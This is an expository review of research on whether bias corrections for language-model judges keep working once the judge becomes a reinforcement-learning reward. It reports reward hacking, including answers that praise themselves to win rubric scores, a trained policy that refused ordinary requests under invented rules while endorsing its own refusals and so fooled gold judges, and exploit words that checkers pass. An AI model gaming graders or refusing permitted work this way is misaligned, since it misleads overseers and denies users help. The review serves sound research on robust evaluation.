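# Whether bias corrections for AI judges keep working when the judge becomes a training reward

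## Judges, their biases and their use as rewards

A language model judge is a language model that grades the answers of other models. Developers began using them because most chatbot requests, such as those for medical advice or a summary, have no answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the practice. It found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. It also found biases in the judges and proposed ways to correct some of them. Some researchers have since trained judges to be less biased. Simpler corrections leave the judge unchanged and alter only how an evaluator prompts it or reads its output.

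Judges are now used to train models as well as to evaluate them. In reinforcement learning, a developer samples answers from the model being trained, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. Increasingly, a judge provides the scores. A bias correction that works in evaluation may or may not keep working when the judge's scores are used as rewards.

AI judging takes two basic forms. In pairwise judging, the judge receives a prompt and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it receives one answer and returns a score, say from 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues noted that pairwise judging scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems compared, while pointwise scores can miss small differences and are less stable when the judge model changes. Reinforcement learning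 needs a number for every answer. Pointwise judging supplies one directly, but a trainer must first convert pairwise verdicts into numbers, for instance win rates.

### Five biases

Order bias is the tendency to favor an answer because of its position in a pairwise prompt, usually the first. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to the judge in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24%. It is unclear how much of this bias remains. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) still found judges favoring the first position on pairs of different answers in seven languages. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no order bias in five newer judges and suggested better instruction tuning as the reason, but it tested pairs of identical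 answers, which the 2023 judges already called ties.

In the classic test of length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased copy in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Newer judges differ even in the direction of the bias. Soumik measures bias on pairs that a fair judge should call a tie, as the share of verdicts for the suspect feature minus the share against it. On this scale, which runs from −1 to 1, Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 for longer answers and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. In the PRIMEAPE data, ten of twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than human annotators did.

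Formatting produced the largest bias in Soumik's comparison. With the content held constant, Gemini 2.5 Pro favored markdown (headings, bullets, bold type) over plain prose by 0.76, and even the most neutral judge, GPT-4o, favored it by 0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose the markdown version between 73% and 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average, which suggests that readability alone doesn't explain the judges' preference.

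Self-praise is text in an answer that claims the answer is good. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, report an example from a training run. The task was to derive a formula from statistical physics. One model's answer said that it included the derivation, that its argument was factual and that each section was clearly labeled, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." It received full marks, 1.000, while another model's answer that wrote out equations received 0.648. When the researchers regraded the suspicious answers with the same judge, instructed to give no credit for such claims, the first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

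The last of the five biases is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own style. It is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one. Zheng and colleagues (2023) could not determine whether the effect existed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered 620 questions from practicing physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question with authorship hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. All eight models favored their own answers, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest. Familiar wording seems to explain only part of this. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation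 of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers whose text was equally predictable to the judge and still found some self-preference, which was clear on coding tasks and barely present on medical ones.

### Five corrections

Order swapping is meant to correct order bias. The evaluator runs the judge twice on each pair, with the answers exchanged the second time, and counts a win only if both verdicts favor the same answer. A variant that takes less compute runs the judge once per pair, in random order, so that the errors average out over many comparisons.

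AI judges accept some wrong answers even on problems they can solve when asked directly. Putting a reference answer in the judge's prompt reduces these errors. Zheng and colleagues report that on ten math questions, each graded with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 passed an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 cases without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one prompt, that the judge checks one by one or together. It is meant to tie the score to specific content, so that the judge's general impression, which length or polish can easily sway, counts for less.

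Calibration maps each score a judge has given to the quality or probability of correctness it represents. It is meant for judges that are too generous, too harsh or predictably biased by something measurable. The length-controlled win rate, which Soumik credits to Dubois and colleagues (2024), is a related method that adjusts for length after judging.

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges into one, which reduces the influence of any single model's quirks, including self-preference. This does not always improve the verdicts. In the PRIMEAPE tests, a majority vote of the top five judges did not beat the best judge alone.

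### From grade to reward

When a program can check an answer, such as a math result or code that must pass tests, reinforcement learning can use the check as the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to open-ended questions in medicine and science by replacing the program with a judge that uses a rubric. For each prompt, a strong model given a reference answer wrote 7 to 20 criteria and labeled them by importance. In the explicit version, the judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. For example, if a rubric has one essential criterion (weight 1.0), one important (0.7) and one optional (0.3), an answer that meets only the essential and optional criteria gets a reward of 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single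 score from 1 to 10.

The implicit version did best. Compared with a judge that gave 1–10 scores without a rubric, it improved the trained model by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond result is more trustworthy because the test has fixed right answers. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so some of that gain could come from the model learning to give the kind of answer GPT-4o-mini scores highly. Training with rubrics still spread quickly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists more than a dozen variants for text, agents, images and audio.

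Many of these variants, like Gunjal and colleagues' original, train with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematics. The model under training is called the policy, and each answer sampled from it is a rollout. A GRPO step draws a group of rollouts for one prompt, scores them all, and gives each an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

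Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how much the policy changes at once.

The second column below shows the scores of four rollouts, with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Training pushes rollout D strongly upward and A equally strongly downward, while B and C have little effect. Now suppose that the judge overrates B by 0.20 because it contains a sentence of self-praise.

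| Rollout | Score | Advantage | Score with B overrated | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.46 | −1.4 | 0.46 | −1.53 |
| B | 0.58 | −0.2 | 0.78 | +1.04 |
| C | 0.62 | +0.2 | 0.62 | −0.24 |
| D | 0.74 | +1.4 | 0.74 | +0.72 |

The update now reinforces B most, including its self-praise, even though B is slightly below average, and it discourages C, which is better. If the judge had overrated all four rollouts by 0.20, the update would not have changed, because the mean would have risen by the same amount. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about picking the best of many samples, where a constant error doesn't change the ranking. The errors that harm training are therefore those that favor some rollouts over others, and many of them depend on text the policy writes.

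The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which the scores hardly vary. If three rollouts score 0.60 and the fourth 0.61, the fourth gets an advantage of about +1.73, more than D got for scoring 0.12 above the next-best rollout. A judge's error of 0.01 is therefore enough to produce a large advantage when the scores would otherwise be equal.

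### Reward hacking

Researchers first carefully measured the cumulative effect of such pushes on reward models, which are trained on human preferences to output a score and were the usual source of reward before prompted judges. Having humans grade every answer throughout training is impractical, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labeled by the gold model. Then they optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

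At first both rose. Then the gold score peaked and began to fall, while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple formula:

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gains peaked later and higher. More preference data also helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the highest attainable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

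This is the standard picture of reward hacking, in which the score a model trains on rises without a matching rise in true quality. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the truth plus independent, well-behaved noise, some optimization would be wasted on the noise, but the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. A fall in the gold score therefore requires something besides this noise, such as a systematic error that the policy can find and repeat. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus a bias term plus noise. In this model, hacking occurs when the bias term grows during training while true quality stalls or drops. Not every imperfect proxy produces the rise and fall, because the outcome depends on how the proxy's errors line up with what the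 policy can do.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same curve for rubric rewards in both medicine and science. Its gold model was a stronger judge that was not used in the reward.

Most of the evidence for the corrections comes from tests on fixed answers. Soumik's best correction, which combines order swapping with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human graders by 11.5 percentage points on 400 pairs of answers. Those answers came from 2023 models, which could not have learned from Claude Sonnet 4, and they did not change in response to their scores. In a GRPO run, each update shifts the answers toward whatever the corrected judge rewards. The test therefore doesn't show whether the correction still removes bias once the model writing the answers has trained on the judge's verdicts.

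## Accuracy on a fixed test and durability under training

A judge's accuracy is how well its verdicts agree with human or gold labels on a fixed set of answers. Evaluators report it as a percentage of matching verdicts or as a correlation between scores. A correction that raises accuracy has removed some bias on those answers. The correction's durability is how much it still reduces bias after a policy has trained against the corrected judge.

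To put a number on durability, take some measure of bias, such as the share of poor answers that the judge passes. Measure it on the starting policy's answers, once without the correction and once with it. The difference is the correction's benefit before training. Then train the policy against the corrected judge, sample fresh answers to the same prompts, and measure the benefit again on those:

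durability = benefit after training / benefit before training

Suppose a judge passes 20% of poor answers without a rubric and 5% with one, a benefit of 15 points. After training, it passes 40% without the rubric and 37% with it, a benefit of 3 points. Durability is the second benefit divided by the first, or 0.2. A value of 1 means the full benefit remains, and a negative value means the policy now writes answers on which the corrected judge is more biased than the uncorrected one. Durability should always be reported with the pass rates, because if the rates after training were 60% and 45%, durability would be 1 even though the corrected judge still passed almost half of all poor answers.

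A second comparison is between the true quality of two policies trained for the same number of steps, one with the correction and one without. It matters because developers care most about the policy they end up with. For methods that pick the best of several samples, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) places the start of reward hacking at a threshold of selection strength. In training, a similar threshold can be measured in steps. A fully durable correction would remove the threshold, but one that moves it from step 300 to step 600 may be enough for a developer who stops at step 400.

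### How training magnifies a small error

Suppose a judge misjudges 1% of the starting policy's answers, so its accuracy on them is 99%. If training makes the misjudged answers 50 times as common, the judge will be wrong about half of the answers it grades, even though the same judge would still score 99% on the original test. When the judge's errors are overratings, reinforcement learning pushes the policy to write more of the misjudged answers.

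The general rule uses the density ratio of an answer, which is its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting policy:

average error after training ≤ average error before training × largest density ratio

The average error after training is the sum, over all answers, of each answer's new probability times the judge's error on it. Each new probability equals the old probability times the density ratio, so replacing every ratio with the largest one gives the bound. In the example the bound is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, which equals the actual error. For real language models the bound is usually much looser. Any long answer has a tiny probability under the starting policy, so the largest ratio can be so large that the bound tells us nothing about the error.

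Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work with an average ratio instead of the largest. Their coverage coefficient C is the mean density ratio over the new policy's own answers, and it gives a second bound:

average error after training ≤ √(C × mean squared error before training)

In the example, half of the trained policy's answers have a ratio of 50 and the other half have a ratio of about 0.5, so C is roughly 25.3. If each misjudged answer counts as an error of 1, the bound is √(25.3 × 0.01), or 0.50 again.

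Huang and colleagues study methods that use a reward model to select among answers sampled from a frozen model. They prove that for any such method there are situations in which its answers fall short of a good comparison policy's by at least a quarter of √(C × squared error), where C now describes the comparison policy. A small average error therefore guarantees little when good answers are rare under the starting model. The simplest method, best-of-N, draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. On grade-school math problems, its accuracy first rose with N and then fell, while the reward model's score for the chosen answers kept rising.

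How much pessimism this theory justifies depends partly on the error measure. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) objects that multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the squared error but not the answers best-of-N picks. With an error measure based on pairwise win rates, best-of-N is optimal. This objection doesn't affect the 50-fold example, which only counts misjudged answers.

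A common defense is a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. This may not help much in the example, because raising the share of misjudged answers from 1% to 50% takes a KL divergence of only 1.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per answer, a small shift for a text of several hundred tokens. The penalty also penalizes large density ratios only weakly. With penalty weight β, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescales. At β = 0.1, an answer that the judge overrates by one full point gains a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, over an equally good answer that it scores correctly. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang et al., 2024) instead proposes the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes the square of the density ratio, so that the largest ratio grows only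 in proportion to 1/β.

These bounds describe what can go wrong, but whether training exploits a judge's errors depends on which answers they affect. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. They prove that errors confined to answers with very low starting probability barely affect the result if training is short. The starting probability required for this guarantee shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the guarantee is of little use in a long run. Some errors even help, because a policy whose proxy underrates mediocre answers is less likely to settle on them and reaches the best answers sooner. For language model judges, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) likewise links exploitation to how often the policy already produces answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

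*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even unlimited training data may not fix the judge, because the data come from the starting policy and the errors that matter occur on other answers. The paper proposes periodically retraining the reward model on the same labeled answers, giving more weight to those the current policy is likely to write. This method changes the judge, which a grading-time correction by definition does not do.

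### Why accuracy is a poor guide to training results

Even before a policy starts to exploit a judge's errors, a more accurate judge may not train a better policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares eight strong reward models with accuracies from 55.5% to 68.5%. Policies trained on them with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the least accurate reward model produced the best policy. The differences between the policies' scores may be noise, but 13 more points of reward model accuracy came with no visible improvement. Shang and colleagues trained four policies on each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

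Part of the reason is that the usual statistics pool answers to different prompts, while GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels. Within a prompt the correlation was only 0.27, because much of the overall agreement reflected which prompts tend to get good answers. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest captured only 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick. Landesberg tested selection from fixed answers, without any training, but GRPO's updates also depend on differences within a prompt, so they face the same weak signal.

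Ties also matter, because GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if every rollout in the group gets the same score. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores, and 67% of the pairs in Landesberg's data received equal scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy depends only on the ranking of answers, not on the distance between their scores. A perfectly accurate reward model that hardly separates good answers from bad ones can therefore train a policy arbitrarily slowly. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences but leaves exact ties unchanged.

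Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found in GRPO runs that the more accurate judging format did not always train the better policy. Their judges checked answers in medicine and science against rubrics, giving each criterion either a true/false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings agreed with the majority verdict of three stronger models less often than true/false verdicts did, but they produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, probably because they created fewer ties. Many of the differences were small, such as 0.269 against 0.261 on HealthBench, and the final grader was a single model, GPT-OSS-120B, from the same family as the training judge.

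These findings are about how much a policy learns, not about durability, which is whether the judge's errors come to dominate as training continues. Accuracy on a fixed test is not enough to determine either.

### Training against corrected and uncorrected judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges first on fixed answers and then as rewards. Following the design of Gao and colleagues, they used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge and had it score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on those scores and used them as training judges. Plain judges output a score immediately, while reasoning judges write out their thinking first. The reasoning judges were trained first to imitate the gold judge's reasoning,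 then with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's.

Three instruction-tuned policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, were trained against these judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. During training, both the training judge and the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

The policies eventually hacked every plain judge. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while the gold score peaked and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, as Gao and colleagues had found with larger reward models. Liu and colleagues tried adding a KL penalty to the runs with the 14B judge, but none of the four weights they tested, from 0.001 to 0.1, prevented the hacking.

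Liu and colleagues also tested a correction in which the gold judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the plain 14B judge received it during both its own fine-tuning and the policy's training. They measured agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers by Krippendorff's alpha, scaled here so that 0 is chance level and 100 is perfect. Rubrics raised agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 for the original Qwen3-14B and from 87.8 to 89.7 for the fine-tuned version. But policies trained with the fine-tuned rubric judge still hacked it in much the same way as before, so a correction that clearly helped on fixed answers had little durability under training.

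That result comes from one experiment on one kind of rubric. The judge read the whole rubric and returned a single score, as in Gunjal and colleagues' implicit version, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a judge marks each criterion separately. The rubrics also added only two points of agreement after fine-tuning.

Reasoning judges gave a different picture. With the 4B and 8B versions the gold score kept rising throughout training, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then fast. The 1.7B reasoning judge did worse, and its policies' gold scores eventually declined. Agreement on fixed answers would not have predicted which judges would hold up:

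| Training judge in Liu and colleagues | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B plain | 87.82 | falls |
| 14B plain, with rubrics | 89.72 | falls |
| 4B reasoning, without imitation stage | 85.10 | falls |
| 8B reasoning, without imitation stage | 85.99 | falls |
| 4B reasoning | 85.94 | rises |
| 8B reasoning | 89.34 | rises |

The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge more closely than any other judge in the table, but the policies trained against it learned to hack it. The 4B reasoning judge's agreement was almost four points lower, but the gold scores of its policies rose. Two judges with nearly identical agreement, 85.94 and 85.99, had opposite outcomes; one had learned from the gold judge's reasoning and the other only from its scores.

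The amount of reasoning also mattered, and in this case higher agreement went with better training outcomes. Liu and colleagues trained 8B judges on the gold judge's reasoning at three levels of effort. From low to medium to high effort, the judges' average thinking length rose from 43 to 200 to 982 tokens, and their agreement rose from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3. Policies hacked the low-effort judge more severely than the medium-effort one, and on average policies trained against either had lower gold scores than those trained with the high-effort judge.

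Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison in a smaller experiment with pairwise judges, where an answer's reward was the share of the other rollouts in its group that it beat. Training took about six times as long this way, so they used only 8B judges and the Llama policy. The plain judge agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of pairs, and the policy trained against it learned to hack it. The reasoning judge agreed on 94.8%, and the gold judge rated its policy very highly.

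### When the policy deceives the gold judge

The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge learned to refuse ordinary requests under invented rules and to add text endorsing its own refusal. The researchers inspected roughly 100 examples and found this behavior consistently. Judged by the gold score alone, the reasoning judges would seem to have solved the problem. That score rose quickly late in training, probably when the policies discovered such strategies.

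The gold judge's prompt already included an instruction to rate an answer very poorly if it seemed designed to win a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times to target this particular pattern, but the judge, gpt-oss-120b, still failed to detect it.

The deception also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. In the public benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. On the creative-writing prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This placed the 8-billion-parameter model just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). On the hard prompts, which are mostly technical questions, the Llama policy scored only 39.1%. The policy trained with the pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on the creative-writing prompts and 86.2% on the hard prompts,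 again with deceptive outputs. However, the two Qwen policies trained with the pointwise reasoning judge scored much lower on Arena-Hard.

A plausible explanation is that imitating the gold judge's reasoning passed on its weaknesses along with its skill. A policy that learned to write answers the training judge overrates would then write answers the gold judge overrates too. The judges that skipped the imitation stage fit this account, because the policies trained against them found exploits that did not work on the gold judge. GPT-4.1 fits it less well, since none of the training judges had learned from it, so some weaknesses must be common to models from different training runs.

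The density-ratio argument applies to a gold judge as well as a training judge. Researchers trust gpt-oss-120b because it grades ordinary answers well, but after a thousand steps of optimization the answers are no longer ordinary. Its scores are therefore stronger evidence of hacking than of improvement. When the training score rises and the gold score falls, hacking is by far the most likely explanation, so the findings that the plain judges and the rubrics failed still hold. When both scores rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have found errors that both judges make. The same doubt applies to the higher gold scores in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of ratings and true/false verdicts.

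### Checks beyond the gold judge

Answer keys and program tests are the hardest checks to fool, because their results don't depend on how persuasive an answer is. A policy that refuses everything would get almost nothing right on a multiple-choice exam such as GPQA-Diamond. But most tasks that developers need judges for have no answer key, and a policy could keep its exam scores while its medical advice got worse.

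Human graders can handle open-ended answers, and *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used them to check an evaluation judge. Its three authors rated 150 responses from 11 models for harmfulness without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.786 between the judge and the humans and 0.807 among the humans. The judge tended to rate some kinds of response as less harmful than the humans did, so the paper relied on its scores for changes over training and not for absolute levels. A human-rated sample for testing durability needs many answers from late in training, where a judge's errors are likely to be concentrated.

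Human judges also make mistakes under optimization, though how often is disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to check the results within 3 to 10 minutes. Training raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24.1 percentage points on the stories and 18.3 on the programs, but barely changed how often the models were correct.

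A later re-examination, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious bugs in the training setup. The reward model never saw the stories, and the policy saw such short excerpts that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. With these problems fixed in one of the three settings and a newer model in use, the reward hacking disappeared and accuracy rose to 72%, compared with about 50% in the original. The re-examination did not repeat the human study. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training produces misleading models. It is better evidence that hurried people can miss many errors when they grade a model optimized to sound right, whatever made the model that way. This narrower point is the one that matters for checking judges.

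Some exploits can be detected without a careful grader. Anyone who read a few of the Llama policy's refusals would have noticed a problem, which is how Liu and colleagues found it. Reading a sample of answers from late in training takes little time and catches crude exploits, although it may miss a subtly wrong derivation.

Changing the evaluation format takes even less effort but is less reliable. Arena-Hard used a different judge, different prompts and pairwise comparison instead of scores, and the Llama policy's outputs still won. Regrading old answers under new instructions has had mixed results. It worked on the self-praise that Wang and colleagues found: scores fell when a language model regraded the answers under instructions not to reward such claims alone. Liu and colleagues tried a similar fix on a pattern they had already identified, but the judge kept rewarding it. Regrading can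 estimate how much a known exploit inflated the scores only if the judge can recognize the exploit from a description.

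## Biases the policy can influence and biases it cannot

A policy can exploit a judge's bias toward long answers by writing longer ones, but it can't exploit a bias toward whichever answer comes first in the judge's prompt, because the training code sets the order. Whether the policy can exploit a bias helps predict whether a correction for it will keep working.

### Splitting the judge's score

Let x be the prompt, y the answer, and z any setting that the trainer chooses independently of the answer, such as the order in which the judge sees two answers, the wording of its instructions, or which of several judges does the grading. The score then has five parts:

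score = q(x, y) + b(x, y) + c(x, z) + d(x, y, z) + noise

Here q is the answer's true quality, and b is bias that depends on the answer, such as extra points for length. The term c is bias that depends only on the prompt and the setting, such as extra points for whichever answer comes first. The interaction d depends on both the answer and the prompt or setting, for example when a confident tone earns more points in first position than in second. The noise averages to zero for every answer.

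A bias is policy-controllable if it depends on features of the answer, which the policy can change, and policy-uncontrollable if it depends only on things the trainer sets independently of the answer.

### What each part contributes to training

The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises its average score fastest. For one prompt it is

gradient = E[score × ∇ log π(y|x)]

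where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction that makes y more likely, and E is the average over answers and settings. Since the score is a sum, each part makes its own contribution to the gradient.

For c, the setting and the answer are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

E[c(x, z) × ∇ log π(y|x)] = E[c(x, z)] × E[∇ log π(y|x)]

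The second factor is always zero:

E[∇ log π(y|x)] = Σ π(y|x) × ∇π(y|x) / π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible answers, whose probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so c contributes nothing to the expected gradient. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same steps to show that subtracting a baseline from the reward does not change what the policy learns.

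The same trick fails for b, which varies with y and has to stay inside the sum:

E[b(x, y) × ∇ log π(y|x)] = Σ b(x, y) × ∇π(y|x) = ∇E[b(x, y)]

This direction raises the average bias and has the same weight in the update as the direction that raises true quality.

For d, averaging over the settings first leaves a quantity d̄(x, y) that depends only on the prompt and the answer, so it acts exactly like b. The noise drops out because it averages zero for every answer. Altogether,

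gradient = ∇E[q(x, y) + b(x, y) + d̄(x, y)]

Suppose a policy pads its answers with probability p, and padding doesn't affect quality. A judge that adds 0.3 to every answer's score raises the average by 0.3, whatever p is. A judge that adds 0.2 only to padded answers raises the average by 0.2p, so the policy can increase its average score by padding more often. Now suppose the judge adds 0.3 to a padded answer shown first and 0.1 to one shown second. Showing every answer equally often in both positions removes the effect of order, but padding still adds 0.2 on average.

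The result for c requires the setting to be independent of the answer. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) states that a baseline may be random and may depend on the prompt, but given the prompt it must be independent of the answer. If the training code always put the longer answer first, a bonus for first position would become a bonus for length.

### What changes in GRPO

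If a judge is equally lenient toward every rollout for a prompt, the leniency cancels within a GRPO group, but the effect of a setting that the trainer draws separately for each rollout, such as presentation order, does not. If two rollouts are equally good and one earns 0.1 more for being shown first, the update reinforces that one. These differences average out over many groups, but until then they add noise to training.

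The derivation is exact for an update that weights each rollout by its score minus the group mean. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that noise in the rewards inflates this divisor, which weakens the learning signal. GRPO also uses clipping to limit how far one update can move the policy. According to *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), flipping pass/fail rewards half the time gives an expected gradient of zero only while the policy stays within the clipping range. Errors the policy cannot influence can therefore affect GRPO training, but they don't reward the policy for producing any particular feature more often.

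Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested both kinds of error. They trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, with an exact answer checker to which they added errors. With a correct checker, Qwen3-1.7B reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker passed half of all wrong answers at random, the model still reached 82.2%. When the checker passed every answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped at 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output. "Certainly" did less damage because the model could put it in front of mostly correct reasoning.

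### Hard cases

A policy can control the length of its answers, but some forms of length bias are hard to exploit. Egashira and colleagues also had the checker pass wrong answers whose length fell within a fixed interval. In most of these runs, the share of wrong answers that passed stayed below 30% throughout training. The policies exploited the bias more successfully when the interval was wide or around 300 tokens, close to the length they settled on anyway. A judge's preference for longer answers is much easier to exploit.

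The policy can also control confident tone and self-praise. Confidence may deserve some credit if confident answers are right more often, and only credit beyond that is bias. This bias can be large. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, one small judge accepted the response "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems" on 90% of math problems, even though no theorems followed and the judge had the correct answer in its prompt.

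A judge's preference for its own model family is partly under the policy's control. The policy's family is fixed before training, so a bonus for family membership alone would be the same for every rollout and would cancel out. But judges usually aren't told which model wrote an answer, so the preference has to come from the text. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) names response style as one influence on self-preference, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work linking self-preference to how predictable the text is to the judge. Rollouts differ in both style and predictability, so a policy from any family could drift toward a style the judge favors. The direction of the bias also varies between judges. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge gave its own family a win rate 3.8 points higher than the other judges did, while a Qwen judge gave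 its own family a win rate 2.8 points lower than the other judges did.

A policy can exploit a judge's preference for certain languages only if it can choose which language to answer in. When every rollout is in the language of the prompt, a preference for that language cancels within the group. When rollouts differ in language, exploiting the preference may raise the reward. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that judges' average scores for identical content differed across languages by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a 5-point scale, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme version, in which the checker rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. The other model, OLMo3-7B, inserted repetitive English words that made the detector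 misclassify its answers.

The policy can't influence random scoring errors, but with a pass/fail judge they still weaken the training signal. Suppose a judge passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones at random. A right answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so the difference that drives learning shrinks from 1 to 0.7. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that such errors mostly slow learning, while errors the policy can learn to trigger can stall or ruin it. Tolerance for noise varies between models. In one experiment they cite, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on the MATH-500 set of math problems when rewards were flipped on 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped.

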